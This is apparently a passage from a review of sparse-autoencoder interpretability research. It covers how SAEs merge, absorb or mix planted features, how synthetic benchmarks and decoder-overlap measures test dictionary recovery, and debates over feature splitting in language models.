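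Anders and colleagues also tried a variant where 75% of inputs contained only one feature, which gives the SAE much better evidence. Each feature occurred alone on 18.75% of inputs and each pair on 6.25%. More SAEs now found the planted features, but not reliably, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty had a consistent effect.

In this variant, the L1 penalty favours the planted features, although the post attributes composed latents to it. A lone feature of strength $a$ needs an activation of $a$ along its own direction and $1.41a$ along the diagonals. Assuming exact reconstruction, the average activation per input is 0.63 with the planted directions and 0.77 with the diagonal ones. The planted directions have the lower penalty whenever more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. The SAEs that still missed them probably got stuck in a poor solution. Till noted in the comments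 that few settings came close to the lowest possible loss on the equal-strength data, and thought this might be due to local minima in such a small SAE.

Till's penalty for latents that are not at right angles to one another didn't help, because rotating the latents together doesn't change the angles between them. With one version of the penalty, some latents collapsed onto the same direction and stayed there.

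The design is also unusual because it has as many pairs as features. Two sets of two features give four features and four possible pairs with one feature from each set, so four latents can represent either the features or the pairs. Two sets of ten would give 20 features and 100 pairs. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the planted features once each pair was rare enough. Anders later wrote that this design was probably not the best way to study the problem.

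### Composition with spare latents

A later post, *Broken Latents* (2024), reports composition without the special geometry. Its data contained four features at right angles to each other in 20 dimensions. Each occurred independently on 20% of inputs, always at strength 1. Each feature therefore occurred alone on about 10% of inputs, which is ample evidence that it is separate.

The SAE had eight latents and an L1 penalty. It learned a latent for each of the four features, but also a merged latent for features 0 and 1 together. When the merged latent fired, the single latents for those two features did not. Of the other three latents, one was a duplicate and two were dead. A correct SAE would have had four dead latents, so the two here are not a defect.

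This is the composed latent that Till predicted, and it formed even though the two features were independent and occurred together on only 4% of inputs. Features 2 and 3 occurred together just as often, so a latent for that pair would also have lowered the penalty, but the SAE did not form one even though it had spare latents.

When the experimenters tied the weights, so that each latent used the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, the SAE learned exactly the four features and the other four latents died. With tied weights, the single latents can't have the inhibitory encoder weights that would keep them off when the pair latent fires.

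### When one feature implies another

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces absorption, where the latent for a specific feature fires in place of the latent for a more general one. They built 50-dimensional inputs from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, still on 5% of inputs overall. Now the latent for feature 0 did not fire when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features. The SAE still correctly recovered features 2 and 3, which remained independent.

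This SAE had enough latents, and both the correct and the absorbed solution reconstruct the data exactly. Only the penalty separates them, so even a tiny weight is enough to favour absorption. The companion post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) describes a harder case, in which feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. Absorption then causes errors on those inputs, and the strength of the penalty matters:

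| When feature 1 occurs | L1 weight | Both present: general latent | Both present: specific latent | Feature 1 alone: specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with feature 0 | 0.00003 | 0 | 1.42 | Never happens |
| 95% with feature 0 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| 95% with feature 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 |

The last two rows differ only in the L1 weight, so they are the most direct evidence that sparsity pressure causes absorption. The stronger penalty also distorted the reconstruction. When only feature 1 was active, the SAE reconstructed it as roughly half of feature 1 plus half of feature 0, which was absent.

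Varying the features' strengths weakened absorption but didn't remove it. When feature 0 varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its latent fired at only about 0.2 on inputs where both features had strength 1. It switched off when feature 0 dropped to 0.75. A latent for the sum of the two features can't adjust one relative to the other, so feature 0's latent makes up part of the difference.

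Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. They used 12 features and set the SAE's L0 to 2. Feature 0 occurred on 40% of inputs, feature 1 on 60% of those, and the other ten on 15% of all inputs each, so the true L0 was 2.14. The SAE therefore had slightly fewer active latents per input, on average, than it needed to represent each feature separately, and absorption reduced the number needed to 1.9. Absorption thus doesn't require an L1 penalty, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effects of a low L0.

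Tying the encoder to the decoder removed absorption in the four-feature experiment. A commenter warned that such small models may be too symmetrical for separate encoder weights to help, which would make tying look better than it is. *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still had similar problems.

### One latent for two features

The same nested features, where $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$, give a different result when the SAE has only one latent. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues rotated this latent from $f_1$ towards $f_2$ and calculated the loss at each angle. Its encoder and decoder weights were tied, so one direction described it completely.

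In one case, $f_1$ occurred alone on 30% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 10%. In the other, they swapped the two percentages. Both times the loss was lowest at a direction between $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, and an L1 weight of 0.1 left the minimum where it was. The exact values are easy to work out. If $\theta$ is the angle between the latent and $f_1$, the average squared error is

$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

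where $P_1$ is the share of inputs with $f_1$ alone and $P_{12}$ the share with both. The error is smallest at these angles:

| $f_1$ alone | Both | Best angle | Error at $f_1$ | Error at best angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17° | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 30% | 40° | 0.30 | 0.046 |

Adding the L1 penalty moves the best angle by less than 0.2 degrees, toward more mixing. The mixing therefore comes from the reconstruction error.

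A stronger penalty can reduce the mixing when the features are positively correlated but not nested. $f_2$ then sometimes occurs alone, and a latent that contains part of $f_2$ also fires on those inputs, which increases the penalty. In the trained single-latent SAEs, an L1 weight of 0.1 removed the mixing, but 0.001 didn't. The penalty had no effect for anti-correlated features, because a negative component never makes the latent fire more often.

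Chanin and colleagues then gave the SAE a second latent. The SAE recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the weaker penalty. So the mixing came from having too few latents. Nested features are the exception, because adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

Features that an SAE lacks latents for don't distort its other latents if they are independent of the rest. In another experiment, *Broken Latents* trained an SAE with five latents on 20 features of varying strength and frequency. When all 20 were independent, the SAE learned the five that contributed most to the squared error, and its latents contained nothing of the other 15. *Broken Latents* then made feature 12, which had no latent of its own, occur whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The latents for 5 and 7 each took on part of feature 12, along with a small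 negative part of each other. The negative parts probably keep the SAE from counting feature 12 twice when both latents fire.

### An L0 slightly too low

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it can't activate enough latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present per input (a true L0 of 2). Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five.

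They trained another SAE with L0 at 1.8, starting from the correct solution so that any change had to come from training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0 but did not pick up each other's features. This component had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the planted features. Small overlaps between the feature directions, like those in superposition, made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

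A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common features occurred on roughly a third of inputs and the rarest on about 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| L0 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent contains parts of other features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features recovered |
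| 18 | Many latents are correct, but others are mixtures |

An L0 that is too high is therefore harmful as well, but it leaves part of the dictionary intact.

JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to the setting, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. This is probably because a latent that fires for a real feature reduces the error far more than it adds to the penalty, so a moderate change in the weight doesn't change which latents fire. Planted features make that gap unusually clear, and a real network with many faint features might not have one.

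Too few latents and too low an L0 can also occur together. With only 25 latents for the same 50 features, an SAE can at best represent the 25 most common features, which have a true L0 of 7.6. SAEs with an L0 near 7.6 had the cleanest latents, but those latents still contained parts of the features that had no latent of their own. Setting L0 correctly doesn't make up for missing latents, and the correct L0 depends on the width of the SAE.

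Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether an SAE recovers when L0 is wrong only at the start of training. They moved L0 steadily to the correct value, 11, over 25,000 steps and held it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a low L0 drives the latents into a local minimum that is hard to leave, whereas a high L0 doesn't put similar pressure on them. More than 5,000 steps at the correct L0 might have repaired more of the incorrect latents, but starting too high still looks safer than starting too low.

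### Telling the causes apart

A merged latent can look much the same whatever produced it. The experiments separate the causes by changing one condition at a time:

| Cause | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity pressure | L1 weight from 0.02 to 0.005 | The general latent fires again, though more weakly than it should |
| Too few latents | One latent to two, for correlated features | Mixing disappears |
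| L0 too low | L0 from 1.8 to 2.0 | Mixing disappears |
| Data that don't determine a unique basis | More inputs with a single feature | SAEs find the planted features more often, but not reliably |

The remedies can conflict. Extra latents reduce hedging but allow absorption and latents that represent pairs of features. A weaker L1 penalty reduces absorption but can allow more hedging between positively correlated features.

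Merged latents caused by sparsity pressure, a shortage of latents or a low L0 are artifacts of the training setup, whereas an ambiguous basis is a property of the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions there is no ambiguity. Suppose each input contains at most $K$ features, every combination of $K$ features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, and different sparse combinations never produce the same activation vector. Then any other dictionary that meets the last condition and reconstructs the data exactly needs at least $K$ latents on some inputs, or at least $2K$ if it has fewer latents in total.

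They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which would take "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". If two features always occur together, the data has no examples that separate them.

Several of the small experiments don't meet these conditions. In the plane that Anders and colleagues studied, $x_1$ and $x_2$ point in opposite directions and cancel out, so different combinations can produce the same vector. When every feature has strength 1, as in the eight-latent experiment, one latent can replace two without error. Features in real networks vary in strength, so composed latents probably form less easily there than in these experiments. But the theorem doesn't rule out such latents in practice, because it covers only exact reconstruction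 and SAE training trades some accuracy for sparsity.

Examining the rest of the network would resolve the ambiguity in the equal-strength data, but collecting more activations would not. The output layer computes $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ separately, so the network uses the planted features. An SAE trained only on the activations does not receive that information.

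## Whether the correct dictionary wins on sparsity and reconstruction

Ranking SAEs by their sparsity–reconstruction curves makes sense only if an SAE with the right features would rank highest. With synthetic data, researchers can build such an SAE by hand and test whether it does.

### A ground-truth SAE on the usual plot

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran this test on their 50 orthogonal features, of which an average of 11 are active per input. Their ground-truth SAE has one latent per feature, with encoder and decoder directions equal to the feature's direction and all biases set to zero. They limited it to an L0 of 5 and compared it with an SAE trained at the same L0, using 100,000 inputs. The trained SAE's latents were all mixed, but its squared error was 2.73, against 4.88 for the ground-truth SAE.

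The ground-truth SAE exactly reconstructs about five features and leaves out the other six. Its error is the sum of the squared strengths of the missing features, about 0.8 per feature. The trained SAE also fires only five latents, but each one adds a little of the features that tend to accompany its own, which lowers the error by 44%.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then plotted reconstruction error against L0 for the trained and ground-truth SAEs. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents barely resembled the planted features. At 11, training recovers all 50 features, so the advantage disappears. Above 11, the ground-truth SAE reconstructs every input exactly, because the features are orthogonal and the extra latents contribute nothing, so no other SAE can have lower error.

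A researcher with a perfect training method could therefore reject it after comparing curves at low L0. This comparison puts the correct SAE at a disadvantage because it can't use all the latents it needs. Researchers create the same disadvantage whenever they compare SAEs at an equal L0 below the true one, which they don't know.

Composed latents are a problem even at the true L0. In the earlier example with two features and a latent for the pair, the composed dictionary reached zero error at an L0 of 0.4, while the correct one needed 0.6. The correct dictionary therefore has higher error than the composed one at any L0 below 0.6, and can only match it at 0.6 or above.

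### SynthSAEBench

A test with fifty features that don't overlap is easy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to be closer to a language model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimization then pushes them apart. On average, a feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

Firing frequencies fall off roughly as word frequencies do, from 40% of inputs for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. The generator adds weaker correlations by drawing correlated random numbers for each input, one for each feature. A feature becomes a candidate to fire if its number exceeds a threshold. On average, 34 features fire per input.

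Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on this data at L0 values from 15 to 45. Three were L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. The fourth, the Matryoshka SAE, has to reconstruct the input using only the first 128 latents, then the first 512, then the first 2,048, and finally all 4,096, which encourages it to put general features in the earliest latents. The fifth, Matching Pursuit, picks the latent whose decoder direction best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains, so it needs no separate encoder.

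They measured recovery in two ways. One pairs latents with planted features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The other is an F1 score for firing, which is high only if a latent fires on most inputs that contain its feature and on few that don't.

Reconstruction and recovery gave nearly opposite rankings. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both recovery measures but reconstructed poorly, whereas Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. The best F1 for any SAE was about 0.88, while simple classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the same activations, using the correct answers as labels, averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect the features more accurately than the SAEs did. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so some mixing was to be expected.

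Matching Pursuit's good reconstruction seems to come from chance overlaps between directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, while the other designs explained less of the variance.

A rough calculation shows why. After the first few latents have fired, the best match among 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the remaining squared error in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536 dimensions, whether or not it corresponds to a feature that is present. A method that searches for the best match at every step benefits from these chance matches.

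Stronger correlations between features had a milder effect in the same direction. They raised the variance explained for every design except Matryoshka, and slightly lowered F1. This is consistent with the ground-truth test, where mixing correlated features reduced the error.

### A conflicting result on the same data

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with their own settings. They measured recovery by finding the closest latent to each planted feature and averaging the cosine similarities:

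| Design | Variance explained, L0 20 | Recovery, L0 20 | Variance explained, L0 100 | Recovery, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here the two rankings are identical at an L0 of 20, and at 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK swap places, by tiny margins. Matryoshka comes last in recovery, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best. Raising L0 to 100, about three times the true value, improved recovery in every design, which is hard to reconcile with the damage a high L0 caused in the 50-feature data.

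The two papers use different training settings and recovery measures, and neither isolates which difference is responsible. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a recovery percentage depends on how latents are matched to features, and that decoder directions and firing patterns can be most accurate at different values of L0. A claim that one design recovers features better than another should therefore state the measure used. Even so, the table shows that reconstruction can be a useful guide to recovery, at least among designs that select latents in similar ways.

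### The same reconstruction with different features

In the synthetic data that Korznikov and colleagues built with 3,200 features, reconstruction quality did not indicate which design had recovered more of the features. All four designs explained the same variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The number of latents and L0 were both set correctly, so neither a shortage of latents nor a low L0 explains the gap.

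The SAEs could explain much of the variance while missing over 90% of the dictionary partly because a few features account for most of the activity. Feature frequencies range from about one input in 300,000 to one in 16. It follows from this distribution that the most common 7–9% of features produce 50–60% of all firings, and the SAEs recovered mostly common features.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also gave every feature the same frequency. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents per input allows fewer alternative solutions, but they didn't test this.

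The data are also very crowded, with about 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions, where random directions typically overlap by 0.1. An encoder that projected the input onto each planted direction would pick up interference of about 0.5 from the other active features, compared with a true signal of about 1. By this estimate, more than 50 absent features would give readings above 1 on a typical input. Even the correct dictionary would then often activate the wrong latents and reconstruct the input less accurately.

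*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a failure that is visible in sparsity but not in reconstruction. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active at once. In 200 training runs with an L1 penalty, reconstruction was almost perfect, but no SAE recovered the whole dictionary. Under the best settings, an average of 3.6% of the features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A further 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure gave similar results.

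These SAEs used 10 to 28 times as many firings as the planted features would need. In one setting, the average latent fired on 48% of inputs, although each planted feature fired on only 3%. So most latents may have been dense even though no feature in the data was. The count includes extremely faint activations, so a stricter cutoff would give a lower figure.

The planted features, with their exact strengths, would have zero error at an L0 of about eight and would easily beat the trained dictionaries on the usual plot of reconstruction error against sparsity, but training did not find them. Plascencia leaves open whether the cause is the one-layer encoder, the finite data or the path that training took. No latent met the paper's definition of a merger of two features, even though theory predicts mergers for the nested features in some of these datasets.

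### Partly random SAEs on real models

For language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared their partly random SAEs with fully trained ones. They reasoned that the partly random SAEs should score much worse on any measure that reflects learned features. One variant had a frozen random decoder, and another had a frozen random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

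The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent classifies texts by attributes such as language or sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the latents alters one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
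|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true only if one picks the best baseline for each score, since no single baseline does well on all of reconstruction, probing and editing. Reconstruction also distinguished trained from partly random SAEs better than the other two scores did. Across three layers of two models, the trained SAE had a statistically significant advantage in variance explained in all 30 comparisons, but in only 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

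The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.02. The encoder is unrestricted, so the latent can also learn to fire on the right inputs. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of firing. In that test, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas latents in the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

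The paper also reports that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. It explained 86% at the end, so most of the improvement in reconstruction came before the latents had moved far towards any feature.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six alternatives to reconstruction, and none separated SAEs as clearly as squared error did. Scores on two of them, a version of probing-based editing and a test of removing spurious correlations, worsened as training went on when the tests edited many latents at once. These results help explain why researchers keep using reconstruction, though Chanin points out that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

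### How far the synthetic results carry over

Every synthetic dataset here builds activations by adding fixed directions. Real networks may not work this way, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that some concepts lie on circles. Such a concept has no single correct direction, so it is unclear what a ground-truth SAE with one latent per feature would be. They respond that SAEs fail even when features are linear, so nonlinear features aren't needed to explain a failure, though they could still contribute to failures on real networks.

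The 3,200-feature data can be criticized for having independent features, but SynthSAEBench and the ground-truth test both include correlations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. That isn't certain, because their data are unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench.

Even SynthSAEBench's features may overlap more than a real model's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, because overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. They consider this a reasonable baseline. If real models have fewer than a billion features, the benchmark is harder in this respect, and an SAE that fails on it could still succeed on a language model.

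In its favour, SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs score well on benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly. However, researchers already knew about these patterns, and data with quite different settings might reproduce them too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or level of correlation.

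The ground-truth comparison needs fewer assumptions. A single counterexample shows that a lower curve doesn't guarantee a better dictionary, but the size of the effect depends on how far L0 is below the true value. In a real network, that value may not be well defined, since L0 counts a barely active feature as much as a strong one. If feature strengths fade gradually towards zero, every practical SAE leaves some features out. But the incentive to mix in a missing feature is proportional to its strength, so leaving out faint features should distort the latents much less than leaving out six strong ones.

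## Merged latents in language models

Language models have no planted features to compare latents with, so researchers look for side effects of merging. For example, latents that share a piece of the same feature should overlap, and a latent that represents a combination of features should decompose into simpler directions.

### Overlap between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap with a quantity they call $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. For an SAE with $h$ latents and decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$,

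$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

Suppose two latents track different features, but both also contain a third feature, with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$. If the features are orthogonal, the cosine similarity of the two latents is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. Taking the absolute value prevents these products from cancelling when a feature enters some latents positively and others negatively.

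The measure $c_{\text{dec}}$ detects mixing that affects many latents at once, but it is nearly insensitive to composition. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would give a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.017. If every latent contained the same feature with a weight of 0.2, every pair would overlap by about 0.04 and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would more than double. A composed latent for a pair of features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the latent for each feature alone, but an SAE with 32,768 latents has over 500 million pairs, so giving every latent ten neighbours that close would raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ by only 0.0002.

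On the synthetic data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features in 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped. With only 25 latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, the true L0 at that width.

### L0 sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, at many values of L0. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises sharply when L0 falls below about 200. Above that point, the Llama curve has a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. The Gemma curve has a long, shallow stretch, so the exact position of its minimum means little.

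They also tested the SAEs with sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect some property of a text from only a few latents. Across more than 100 such tasks, performance peaked near the same elbow. This is consistent with a low L0 mixing features, because a mixed latent is a noisy detector. But a low L0 could also hurt probing without mixing. Only the strongest latents fire, so a latent for a faint property might not fire even if its direction is correct.

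On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had a high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probed poorly at low L0. At high L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less for JumpReLU SAEs, which also probed much better. The minimum $c_{\text{dec}}$ occurred at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the difference comes from BatchTopK's single threshold for all latents. They found a hint of this when they projected activations onto the BatchTopK decoder directions. A mixed latent contains bits of many features, so its projections should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate group of very large projections had appeared. They take this to mean that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single L0 is right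 for every latent in a BatchTopK SAE.

Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they conclude is too low. SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B can be compared directly with the correct L0 they found there, 200–250. The comparison is less direct for other SAEs, because the right L0 depends on the model and the number of latents, and they ran sweeps on only a few layers. They recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ to rule out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, rather than to find the exact optimum. Where labelled data exist, they also advise checking it against tests such as probing.

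### Taking latents apart

Composition needs a different test, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) provided in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents trained on GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own (meta-latents) and had to reconstruct each decoder direction from about four of them on average.

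One latent in the original SAE fires on Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE splits that latent's direction into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. It splits a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The Californian cities meta-latent looks more like an association than a part of the concept, as one would expect from mixing.

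To test whether such descriptions were accurate as well as plausible, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions got only slightly worse. So the large SAE's latents are to a considerable extent combinations of directions that a smaller SAE also learns.

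A second experiment, called stitching, moved latents between SAEs of different sizes. Some latents from a larger SAE reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error when added to it, so they carried information it had missed. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half its size. Other latents from the larger SAE duplicated information the smaller one already had and worked only as replacements for its latents. Swapping them in lowered L0 on average, as expected under composition. If one latent had split into two narrower ones that never fire together, L0 would have stayed the same. Some of the replacements also closely matched several of the smaller SAE's latents at once.

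The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than the 5% or so that the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain by chance. If the Einstein latent were just a sum of a few common directions, a good meta-SAE should reconstruct it almost completely. The unexplained 45% could be noise, meta-latents that the meta-SAE failed to learn, or a direction that the network uses for Einstein alone.

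Shared components could also come from latents mixing correlated features. The two smallest SAEs in the study had L0s of 35 and 40. Nobody knows the correct L0 for GPT-2, but if it is much higher, each latent would contain pieces of correlated features, and a meta-SAE would find those pieces too.

### Many latents for "the"

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret feature splitting, such as a wide SAE's many latents for "the". Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic interpreted these latents as finer features in the network, while Till, in *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, interpreted them as combinations of features.

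Bricken and colleagues point out that the finer latents predict different words. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The one for machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for abstract algebra and topology promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

Both readings predict this result, so it does not settle the matter. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model, in which a latent's effect on next-word scores is close to linear. If the network had separate features for "the" and for topology, a latent pointing along their sum would have the sum of their effects. It would promote topology nouns even if the network never treated "the in topology" as a unit.

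They also observed that latents both split and merge as the SAE grows, so the pattern is more complicated than a tree. Till's account explains this easily, since a latent for "the" in topology has two parents. On Anthropic's account, coarse latents would have to cover overlapping groups of fine features, which is possible but less direct.

Other examples favour Anthropic's interpretation. Small SAEs often learn latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Bricken and colleagues argue that computing such a feature in this layer would do little to help the network, which can predict what usually follows a given token without the layer. In larger SAEs, the latent is replaced by many that fire on "P" in different contexts and predict different continuations, and the layer more plausibly computes these.

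The smallest SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger SAE had three. One of the three responds more to letters and another to digits, so these could be combinations of "base64" with "letter" and "digit". But the third responds to base64 that decodes to readable text, which is hard to explain as a combination of two simpler features.

The answer may also depend on which activations the SAE is trained on. Bricken and colleagues used the neurons of an MLP layer, a nonlinear step that can compute whether two things are true at once. Dedicated features for combinations are therefore more likely there. Leask and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Simple sums of features should be common there, so composed latents that merely add existing features are more likely.

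A decomposition like the meta-SAE's can't by itself show whether a merged latent is an artifact or real structure. Bricken and colleagues suggest that real networks place features close together when they occur in similar contexts and have similar effects. Fine features for "the" in algebra and "the" in physics would then share a large component, and a meta-SAE would extract it as though it were a separate part. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires testing whether the network does anything with the combination that it doesn't do with the parts.

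### Whether latents combine predictably

Two studies from 2026 examine combinations of latents more directly. If latents correspond to separate features, adding a detail to a description should activate new latents and leave the existing ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They built 200 sequences, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents fired on the noun in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

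Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the bare noun. This share grew with the number of adjectives and was usually larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half. As a control, Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with independent planted features and compared the latents for a pair of features with those for each feature alone. In sufficiently wide SAEs, the sets nearly matched.

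Both composition and absorption would produce such losses, and Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in language-model SAEs. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. The SAEs for the Gemma 3 models showed much the same pattern as the others, even though they use Matryoshka training, which researchers designed partly to reduce absorption. This is weak evidence, because the SAEs were also trained on different models, and Matryoshka training may reduce absorption without removing it.

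The lost latents' pre-activations (their values before the threshold) don't rule out composition either. In Gemma 3 270M, Bolik and colleagues found that about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had pre-activations near zero at the noun, and few had clearly negative ones. Mistral 7B was an exception, with mostly negative values. Bolik and colleagues interpret the near-zero values as latents fading out rather than being actively suppressed. But in the three-latent solution that Till's argument relies on, the single latents also have pre-activations of exactly zero when both features are present.

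Bolik and colleagues also considered interference, in which new latents push old ones below their thresholds because their directions overlap. They simulated it by adding random combinations of decoder directions to the activations. This caused losses of a similar size in some layers but did not reproduce the increase with depth.

A more ordinary explanation is that the noun's context has changed. In the first prompt "shovel" follows "a", and in the second it follows an adjective. A latent for nouns that come straight after an article *should* switch off in the second prompt. This fits the finding that the first adjective usually causes the largest loss. Inserting a word that changes the grammar but adds little meaning would show how much of the loss is due to the description. In TopK SAEs, which Bolik and colleagues used for GPT-2, some loss is unavoidable because every newly active latent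 displaces another.

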